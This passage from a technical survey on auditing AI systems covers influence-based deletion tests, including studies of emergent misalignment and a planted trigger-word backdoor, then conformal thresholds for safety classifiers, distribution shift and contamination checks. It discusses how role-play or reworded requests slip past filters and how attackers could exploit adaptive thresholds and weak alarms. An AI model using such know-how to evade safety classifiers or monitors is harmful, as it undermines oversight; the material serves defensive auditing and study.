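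Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences for facts named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, giving extra weight to a single name in a short text.

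The main weakness is that the researchers trained each pair of models only once. On the general corpus, the full model reproduced just 52 facts that the filtered model didn't. Two models trained on identical data would also differ in which facts they reproduce, so the missing sentences may not account for all 52.

### Which bad advice causes misalignment

Safety researchers have run deletion tests on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to give bad career advice may give a dangerous answer about a medical emergency. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it many times.

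In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model judge the answers. Over 95% of answers were acceptable before fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards. They then removed 20% of the examples, chosen in various ways, and retrained 12 times for each choice, using four sets of starting values and three data orders.

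| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | About 45% |
| Least harmful, according to a safety classifier | About 47% |

The repetition was necessary because, with one model per condition and 440 answers from each, the standard error of the difference between 45% and 40% would be about 3.3 points, even without any variation between training runs. The researchers also calculated influence from only half the questions and got the same pattern on the full set, so the scores weren't merely fitted to the test.

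The comparisons with random selection and with the classifier, WildGuard, show that influence scores added information here. Identifying harmful text is a different task from finding the examples that change a model most. In a separate test with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, but filtering with it changed the misalignment rate no more than filtering by influence did.

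Influence scores transferred poorly between models. Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. For car advice, the correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Filtering OLMo's data using another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own. This is a problem for auditors who hope to find a frontier model's influential documents by studying a small model instead.

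An ordinary influence query traces the probability of a particular answer back to training documents, which can score highly just because they share the answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the strength of an internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a trait such as "evil". This strength is vᵀa, where v is the direction and a is the model's activity at one layer. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

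The researchers tested this on four fine-tuning sets, each half harmful and half benign, by retraining with the top-ranked examples removed or with only those examples kept. Concept Influence separated harmful from benign examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. On the set with insecure computer code, a model trained on all the data had an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while one trained on a small, highly ranked subset scored about ten times as high. An average over all the data can therefore hide a subset that would do much more harm alone.

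On real data, Kowal and colleagues got the best results from a simpler method, which ranked conversations by how strongly each activated the "evil" direction, without using gradients. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8. The ranking was about 20 times as fast as influence functions. Training on less data also changes a model less, so an auditor would need to compare this result with training on a random 5% to know how much of the improvement came from the ranking. The ranking sometimes failed when the training data looked unlike the behaviour, as when researchers traced "evil" to mistakes in school maths.

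### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, got less encouraging results from deletion. They studied whether four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, decline to answer unanswerable questions. For each model they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then tried deleting them, doubling their weight, or rewriting only their answers. They kept the data order fixed and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

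Deleting or doubling the attributed examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting them worked much better. Replacing their answers with refusals made all four models decline more often, and replacing the answers with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. The researchers saw the same contrast when they tested refusals of unsafe requests.

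Rewriting training examples is useful for repairing a model, but it doesn't confirm an attribution. Replacing an answer with a refusal also trains the model to refuse, so a large effect doesn't show that the original answer caused the behaviour. Deleting the example tests that directly. Deletion may have worked better for bad advice because Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a data set in which every example was harmful, whereas Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a more ordinary set, where the behaviour probably depends a little on many examples.

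### Why groups differ from sums

Most attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. This fails when documents can replace each other. Suppose three documents describe the same way to evade a filter, and any one of them is enough to teach it. Their leave-one-out effects add up to zero, because deleting any one changes nothing, but deleting all three removes the behaviour. In the earlier regression, each of the two copies at x = 10 similarly masked the other's influence.

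The sum can also be too large. If one document introduces a code word and another explains what to do on seeing it, deleting either one removes the behaviour. Adding the two effects then gives twice the effect of deleting both.

In the bad-advice experiments, the effects of training examples were far from additive. Fine-tuning on the full set raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 percentage points, and fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples raised it slightly more. If every example contributed equally and the contributions added up, that 5% would have raised it by only about 2 points. This also explains why removing a random 20% had no effect, since the remaining 80% was far more than enough to produce the full effect.

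An auditor should therefore remove groups that share content, even if some members have low scores. Kowal and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They removed all the examples that activated the same feature. Trying several group sizes also helps. If removing 1% or 5% of the data has no effect but removing 20% changes the behaviour sharply, the documents can probably substitute for each other.

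### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning makes deletion harder to define. The model writes several answers to each prompt, called rollouts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Deleting an early rollout therefore also changes the rollouts the model writes later. Retraining on the original records without that rollout would measure only its direct effect. Retraining with newly generated rollouts would include the later effects, but the two runs would no longer have the same data to compare.

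In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It was first trained on ten ordinary examples, then on 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

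In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect with any seed, so the rewarded rollouts were a cause of the behaviour.

The attribution methods at first seemed to identify rollouts that had received the bonus. About 40% of the rollouts they selected had received it, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well. In this form of reinforcement learning, a step has no effect unless the rewards differ between rollouts for the same prompt, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had identified the steps where the model learned something, but not which rollouts taught the behaviour. Among the early steps with nonzero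 gradients, every method was close to chance.

Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it for the same prompt, after correcting for how fluent the text was. Three seeds gave 49%, 62% and 63%, where chance is 50%. When the second model wrote a new batch of rollouts, its score fell from 62% to 53%. Under identical settings, the planted behaviour appeared on anywhere from 40% to 100% of test prompts.

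One signal was consistent across all three seeds. The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the behaviour when the researcher measured it in the model's own responses. Averaging over a whole response probably hides this signal. Until token-level methods improve, an auditor would learn more by asking the developer to repeat the training run without a particular reward rule or type of task.

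### A protocol for an audit

These experiments suggest a procedure that a developer could run on an auditor's behalf:

1. Choose the behaviour, the way of measuring it and the number of documents to remove before looking at any ranking. Use some prompts to calculate attributions and keep others for the final test.
2. Rank the documents, read those at the top and add near-duplicates to form a group.
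3. Form two comparison groups with the same number of tokens, one at random and one by keyword search.
4. Retrain without each group, and once with all the data, using the same seeds for each condition. Use at least five seeds, and more if the runs vary widely.
5. Keep the number of training steps equal, for example by repeating some of the remaining data.
6. Calculate the paired differences and their intervals. Also measure an unrelated ability, to check that the removal didn't simply damage the model.

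Suppose a developer retrains with five seeds. Removing the attributed documents changes the rate of misbehaviour by −6, −2, −5, −1 and −6 percentage points compared with removing random documents. The average is −4, with a 95% interval from about −6.9 to −1.1. Compared with removing documents found by keyword search, the changes are −3, 1, −2, 2 and −3, with an average of −1 and an interval from −3.9 to 1.9. The auditor could conclude that the attributed documents contribute to the behaviour, but not that influence functions identified more influential documents than the keyword search did.

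If removing the attributed group has no more effect than removing random documents, the ranking may be wrong, or the model may learn the same thing from other documents. Removing a larger group with the same content can help distinguish these explanations. Finding no difference in only a few noisy runs isn't evidence that the documents were harmless.

Developers could follow this procedure today for supervised fine-tuning, where runs are short. For pretraining, they could restart from an intermediate checkpoint and leave the documents out of the remaining data, though this can't remove what the model had already learned from them. Training smaller models from scratch avoids that problem but assumes that the rankings also hold for the large model.

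No published deletion test covers the pretraining of a frontier model. Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Repeated retraining was infeasible at that size, so they checked whether one extra training step on the top-ranked examples made the target answer more likely. LoRIF's examples raised the answer's probability about twice as much as LoGRA's, but training on a document once more at the end is a different intervention from leaving it out of training entirely. It is also untested whether attribution can trace a behaviour that develops over several stages, such as deception that a model learns in pretraining and that reinforcement learning later strengthens.

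## Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts only a threshold on top of it, whereas checking a training-data attribution requires training a model again, often many times. The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets the threshold using labelled examples that were not used to train the model.

Suppose a safety classifier gives each request a score, with higher scores for requests that look more harmless, and a developer wants to block at least 90% of harmful requests. The allowed error rate, α, is then 0.1. The procedure has four steps:

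1. Choose the score before looking at the calibration set. Here it is the classifier's harmlessness score.
2. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases. Here these are harmful requests that played no part in training the classifier.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Block every new request that scores at or below the threshold.

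With 99 calibration cases, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The same steps can produce a set of possible answers instead of a decision to block. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses an image classifier as an example. The score is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores at or below the threshold.

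### Why the guarantee holds

If the 99 harmful requests in the calibration set and one new one are exchangeable, and no two of their scores are equal, the new request's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise this probability.

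The proof uses only ranks, so the model's loss doesn't have to be convex and the model doesn't have to be correct. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the filter is then useless. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would block 90% of harmful requests by blocking about 90% of all requests. An auditor therefore has to measure separately how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

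### How many calibration cases

With nine cases and α = 0.05, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there is no tenth score. No finite threshold provides the guarantee, so the filter would have to block everything. The smallest workable calibration set has 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for a 5% error rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With a set that small, the threshold is the largest score, so a single mislabelled case can determine the threshold.

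The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For one particular set of 99 with continuous scores, the share of future harmful requests that the filter blocks varies around 90% with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), or about 3 percentage points, and has about a 6% chance of being below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. A developer with only 99 cases could use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which leaves a 2.5% chance that the filter blocks fewer than 90% of harmful requests.

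### The jackknife+ and the cost of refitting

Setting data aside for calibration is wasteful when there is little of it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, use every observation for both fitting and calibration when the quantity to predict is a number:

1. Refit the model n times, leaving out one observation each time, and record how far each refitted model misses the observation it did not see.
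2. Predict the new case with each refitted model. Subtract that model's recorded miss to get a lower value, and add it to get an upper value.
3. Sort the n lower values and the n upper values. The interval runs from roughly the α quantile of the lower values to the 1 − α quantile of the upper values.

The ordinary jackknife interval is centred on the prediction from the model fitted to the full data, and in contrived cases it never contains the true value. For exchangeable data, the jackknife+ interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, and usually close to 1 − α. A nominal 90% interval is therefore guaranteed only 80% coverage, and Barber and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) describes a version that leaves out whole groups, which would suit task families.

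Split conformal prediction needs only the one model that the developer has already trained, whereas leaving out one data point at a time requires a refit for each point. An auditor who predicts benchmark scores from computing power for 40 models can refit that regression 40 times in a second, but retraining a frontier model 40 times is infeasible. Leaving out one of ten large groups of data at a time still requires ten refits, which is far too many.

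### Errors that come in degrees

Some errors are partial. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's transcripts might flag two of three harmful steps. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Here the loss could be the share of harmful steps in a transcript that the monitor misses, so B is 1. The rule is to choose the least cautious threshold for which:

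- (sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B allows for the next case having the largest possible loss. With 99 transcripts and α = 0.1, the losses can total at most 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, at most nine cases can be missed, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to set a threshold at which a model should miss, on average, at most 10% of the pixels in a gut polyp. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

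The condition on the loss is easy to violate. For example, if the loss is the share of an answer's remaining claims that are false, it can rise when a stricter threshold removes a true claim. With such losses, the average can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the analyst chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can instead depend on stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the chosen threshold.

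### Removing unsupported claims from answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the best-studied use of conformal prediction on language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They split each answer into separate claims, gave each claim a confidence score, and labelled each one true or false. An answer's conformal score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it. Calibration uses these scores to set a threshold, and a filter then removes every claim whose confidence is at or below it.

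For instance, an answer might contain a true claim with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.7 and another true one with 0.4. The answer's conformal score is 0.7, and a threshold at that level removes the false claim and the second true one. The filter removes fewer true claims when confidence separates true claims from false ones more reliably.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three data sets. They measured confidence by how often a claim reappeared in five further answers to the same question. For short biographies, removing around half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 points, and for maths problems, removing a tenth gave a similar gain. They also repeatedly set the threshold on 25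 random questions from each data set and tested it on the other 25. The share of answers with no false claim varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtering removed more claims on medical questions. With the same confidence score and a 90% target, the filter kept 24% of the claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. Learning the best combination of four scores raised this to 39%. They also let the target vary so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", the filter removes nearly the whole answer at a 90% guarantee and keeps almost all of it at 63%. The varying guarantees were accurate on average, but few patients would accept a 63% chance that their medical advice contains no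 errors.

Newer models still have this problem. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested GPT-6 Luna as an agent that decides whether to search for more evidence before answering. They took 60 questions from each of three data sets and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the results for the Google questions. The last column is calculated from the second and fourth.

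| Target | Questions that still get an answer | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers given | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

The guarantee applies to the last column, which counts an empty answer as containing no false claims. At the 95% target, an answer that reaches the user has only an 89% chance of being fully supported. Since 65% of the answers were fully supported before filtering, the filter must have erased fully supported answers to at least 48% of the questions. It erased so many partly because, with only 30 calibration cases, a 95% target sets the threshold at the largest score. The share of answers erased also depends on the questions. On a set of trivia questions, 51% still got an answer at the same target.

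Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and how many still contain enough information to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. In maths and other reasoning, a true step may make no sense once the filter has removed the step before it, a problem that *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses.

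### Thresholds for safety classifiers

Much less has been published on safety classifiers. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) uses a version of conformal prediction that can defer. The prediction set for a request can contain "safe", "harmful", both or neither. If it contains exactly one label, the system acts on that label. Otherwise, it flags the request.

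A set with both labels always contains the right one, so these deferrals count as successes under the guarantee, just as empty answers count as factual. If a classifier with a 10% error rate defers half of all requests in this way, up to 20% of its automatic decisions could be wrong. An auditor should ask for the share of requests deferred and the error rate among the rest.

Catching more harmful requests also means paying for more review. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a threshold that catches 90% of them also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then read 180 harmful requests and 490 harmless ones. If catching 99% means flagging 30% of the harmless requests, they read 198 harmful and 2,940 harmless ones. The stricter threshold catches 18 more harmful requests, but reviewers have to read 2,450 more harmless ones, or about 136 for each additional harmful request caught.

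### An average can hide a group

The developer calibrated the filter at the start of this section only on harmful requests. If the developer had calibrated it on all traffic, with an allowed error rate of 10% and harmful requests making up 2% of the total, the filter could have missed every harmful request and still been right 98% of the time. Calibrating only on harmful requests prevents this, but the guarantee is then an average over those requests. If 5% of them are in a language the classifier handles poorly, the filter could miss all of those and still block 90% of harmful requests overall.

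Marginal coverage is coverage on average over all cases, and conditional coverage is coverage for each particular input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25.

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual patient only if its intervals are infinitely long on average. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set contains no exact match for a new input, so we can't use the data to rule out that the model fails at exactly that point.

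A weaker aim is to protect every group above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. To allow at most 10% errors in any group that makes up at least 2% of cases, a developer can set the overall error rate to 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, at most 10% of its cases would be wrong. This requires at least 499 calibration cases and a very cautious threshold. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method that protects all such groups can do much better.

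Protecting groups that the developer can name is more practical. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group, but ten groups of 99 cases would need 990 labels. Cherian and colleagues instead fit the threshold as a function of the prompt's features, which also works for overlapping groups. They tested this on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims in each. With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how often people viewed the subject's page. Their method brought the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

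*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) avoids naming groups by predicting a threshold for each prompt from a numerical summary of its meaning. It then corrects the predictions with a second calibration set, but the guarantee still holds only on average. None of these methods covers a kind of attack that is missing from the calibration set, because exchangeability then fails. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that coverage often falls below the target in such cases.

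### Errors in the calibration labels

The guarantee depends on accurate labels. Suppose labellers mistake 10% of harmful requests for harmless, so those requests never enter the calibration set. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests they recognise would block only 81% of all harmful requests if it missed every one that the labellers missed. This is plausible because subtly worded requests can be hard for both to detect.

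Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier work by crowd-workers. Later studies needed more labels and mostly used language models to produce them. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written some of the reference answers. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, each model family checked its own claims, so if a model repeated a misreading when checking, the claim would be marked as supported.

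An auditor can test the final result by having experts label a fresh random sample of the requests the filter let through. But for the filter that catches 180 of 200 harmful requests, the 9,330 requests that pass include only 20 harmful ones. A sample of 500 would contain about one harmful request on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

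## Checking whether test conditions match deployment

Conformal thresholds and test scores rely on new cases being exchangeable with the old ones. This assumption can fail in several ways, and detecting each requires different evidence.

| What changes | Example | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers start writing in new languages | Recent requests, even without labels |
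| Settings | The provider compresses the model to save memory | Answers to the same prompts before and after |
| Attackers | People rewrite a request until the filter lets it through | Labelled samples of requests that passed |
| Training data | The model trained on the test questions | The probability it gives to the published test |
| Behaviour under test | The model refuses more often when it recognises a test | Answers to the same requests with and without signs of a test |

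### The same model in different settings

Providers often change how they run a model without retraining it. They may store its weights at lower precision (quantization) or change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how such changes affect a conformal guarantee. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks with fixed lists of answers. They ran each model at three levels of precision and four temperatures, for a total of 12 settings.

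The target was for 90% of prediction sets to contain the right answer. The table shows average coverage across the eight models at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5. The MobileActions row is calculated from the published results for each model.

| Task | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
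| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The questions and the trained model stayed the same. Calibrating on a mixture of all 12 settings didn't solve the problem either, giving 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

For example, suppose a question has two one-letter answers, and at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong one a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between them, so the right answer's probability falls to 6%. A rule that keeps every answer above 10% would keep the right answer at temperature 1 but drop it at 0.5. The model's first choice is the same at both temperatures, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

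It is hard to predict how much thresholds from other settings will change coverage, or in which direction. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14 at temperature 0.5, they raised average coverage from 90.8% to 94.6%. Averaged over all four temperatures, they lowered it to 56.7%, and the worst thresholds lowered it to 22.0%.

One remedy is to calibrate separately in every setting and use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. If each threshold is valid for its own setting, the most cautious one is valid for all of them. However, this makes the prediction sets larger. At 4-bit precision, the average set size across the four temperatures and eight models grew from 2.0 to 3.8 of the five answers on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have at most ten answers, it grew from 7.1 to 8.9, so the sets excluded almost no answers. Most of the increase occurs at the higher temperatures, because temperature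 0.5 already needs nearly the most cautious threshold.

For a safety filter, the equivalent drawback would be blocking more harmless requests. The remedy also covers only the settings on the list. The models tested were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. An auditor can still ask for the settings used in calibration and compare them with those used in deployment.

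### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

Suppose 80% of the harmful requests in a calibration set are direct and 20% use role-play. A filter blocks 95% of the direct ones and 70% of the role-play ones, so it blocks 90% overall. If half of next month's harmful requests use role-play, it will block only 82.5%.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for such a change. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common such inputs are in deployment, divided by how common they were in calibration. Here a direct request gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a role-play request gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The developer then raises the threshold until the blocked cases carry 90% of the total weight. (The total includes the new case's own weight, counted as if it had the worst possible score.)

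Uneven weights make the threshold less precise. The effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², so 1,000 calibration cases with these weights provide about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in deployment must also appear in the calibration set. It also requires the relation between input and outcome to stay the same. If attackers learn to write better role-play prompts, the filter may block only 40% of them instead of 70%, and even correct weights would then give the wrong threshold.

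Text also requires estimating the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and converting its predicted odds into weights. If a filter is calibrated only on harmful requests, its weights should compare past harmful requests with current harmful ones, but unlabelled traffic doesn't show which requests are harmful.

Lin and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They represented each question by 384 numbers that summarise its meaning and estimated the weights from those numbers. They replaced the new case's weight with the largest calibration weight, because a very large weight on the new case can make the prediction set include every answer. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models missed the 90% coverage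 target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made the sets modestly larger, but coverage on some pairs was still below 90%.

### How much coverage a change can cost

In 2023, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved a bound that requires neither overlap nor an unchanged relation between input and outcome. For weights chosen in advance, it is:

- coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ πᵢdᵢ

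Here πᵢ is calibration case i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores, including the new one, and their joint distribution after the new score and score i swap places. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. If the scores are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distribution of score i and that of the new score.

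Suppose half of the weight is on recent cases, whose score distribution is 0.01 away from the current one, and half is on older cases, whose distribution is 0.05 away. The loss is at most 2 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 6 percentage points. Moving 90% of the weight to the recent cases lowers this limit to 2.8 points but also reduces the effective number of cases. Lin and colleagues extended the bound to weights estimated from the data.

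Nobody can calculate these distances without labels for new cases, so the bound doesn't certify a deployed filter. An auditor can still use it for a sensitivity analysis. With equal weights and a 90% target, coverage stays above 80% if the score distribution has moved by less than 0.05.

### Adjusting the threshold after each result

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that doesn't model the change at all. It starts with the target error rate α and updates a working rate after each labelled case:

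- αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the filter missed case t and 0 if it caught it, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.1. A lower rate makes the next threshold more cautious. The changes cancel out when the filter misses one in ten harmful requests.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an attacker chooses. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the average error rate after T cases is within 0.91/(0.01 × T) of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so an attacker who finds a new trick could still get many requests through before the threshold adjusts. A filter could also meet the target by blocking everything 90% of the time and nothing the rest of the time.

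The method needs quick feedback about misses. A safety filter gets that feedback only if people promptly review samples of the requests it let through, few of which are harmful.

### Alarms on safety classifiers

Leong tested an alarm for changed inputs and a weighted correction on four safety classifiers. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with an earlier set of the same size, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of the two sets that fall below the same score. Leong simulated 800 runs with five kinds of change. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. With sets of 100 scores, it took an average of about 40 requests to detect the change.

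These results don't show that the alarm detects a loss of accuracy. Most of the changed inputs were harmful and the earlier ones were benign, so a classifier that worked perfectly would also have set off the alarm. The alarm could easily miss a successful attack. If 2% of requests are harmful and attackers make all of them score like harmless ones, the statistic moves by at most 0.02, but with two sets of 100 scores it needs to reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level.

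The weighted correction failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimated the weights could separate old from new requests perfectly, so every calibration case got the same minimum weight and the weights carried no information. Reducing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage by 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 points for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this for only one kind of change, inputs from a different period. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed, realistic traffic unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on similar traffic.

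### Test questions in the training data

The methods so far assume exchangeability or try to repair it. An auditor can also treat it as a hypothesis to test. In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues used this idea to check whether a language model had trained on a benchmark:

1. Calculate the probability the model gives to the benchmark's questions in their published order.
2. Shuffle the questions 99 times and calculate the probability of each shuffled version.
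3. Rank the published order among the 100 versions.

If the order was arbitrary and the model never saw the published file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It then has a 1% chance of scoring above all 99 shuffles, so that result gives p = 0.01. Oren and colleagues also split benchmarks into parts and combined the results, which gives stronger evidence for the same number of shuffles. They found little sign of widespread contamination in the open models they tested.

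The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the published questions are sorted by topic or difficulty, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen it. If the developer shuffled the questions before training, or trained on paraphrases, the model may have learned the answers but not the order. The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, which providers of frontier models rarely make available, so in practice the developer would have to run the test.

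Later work creates the randomness deliberately. Saksham Rastogi and colleagues (2025) write several paraphrases of a benchmark, publish one and keep the others private. If a model assigns systematically higher probability to the published paraphrase than to the private ones, it probably trained on it. The test doesn't depend on question order, but the benchmark's creators have to prepare the paraphrases before publication. Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) apply the same logic to a developer's own shuffled training data. Models memorize later examples better, so if another company's model assigns higher probabilities to examples late in the shuffle, it probably derives from the developer's model.

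### Checking which model is answering

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tests whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and a trusted copy of the model and collects several answers from each. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the labels "provider" and "trusted copy" are exchangeable. The auditor can therefore shuffle the labels many times and check whether the observed difference between the two sets of answers is unusually large compared with the differences after shuffling.

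Gao and colleagues measure the difference between two sources by counting the positions at which pairs of answers to the same prompt match. They add the average numbers of matches within the two sources and subtract twice the average between them. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median power to detect compressed or watermarked versions was 77.4%.

In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints (services offering a particular model) at nine companies, all of which claimed to run one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differences were as large as if the provider had substituted another company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

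The other 20 endpoints didn't necessarily run the published weights. Commercial services usually return text instead of tokens, which makes the test weaker. On text, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. A detected difference isn't always harmful, since answers can change a lot without becoming less accurate.

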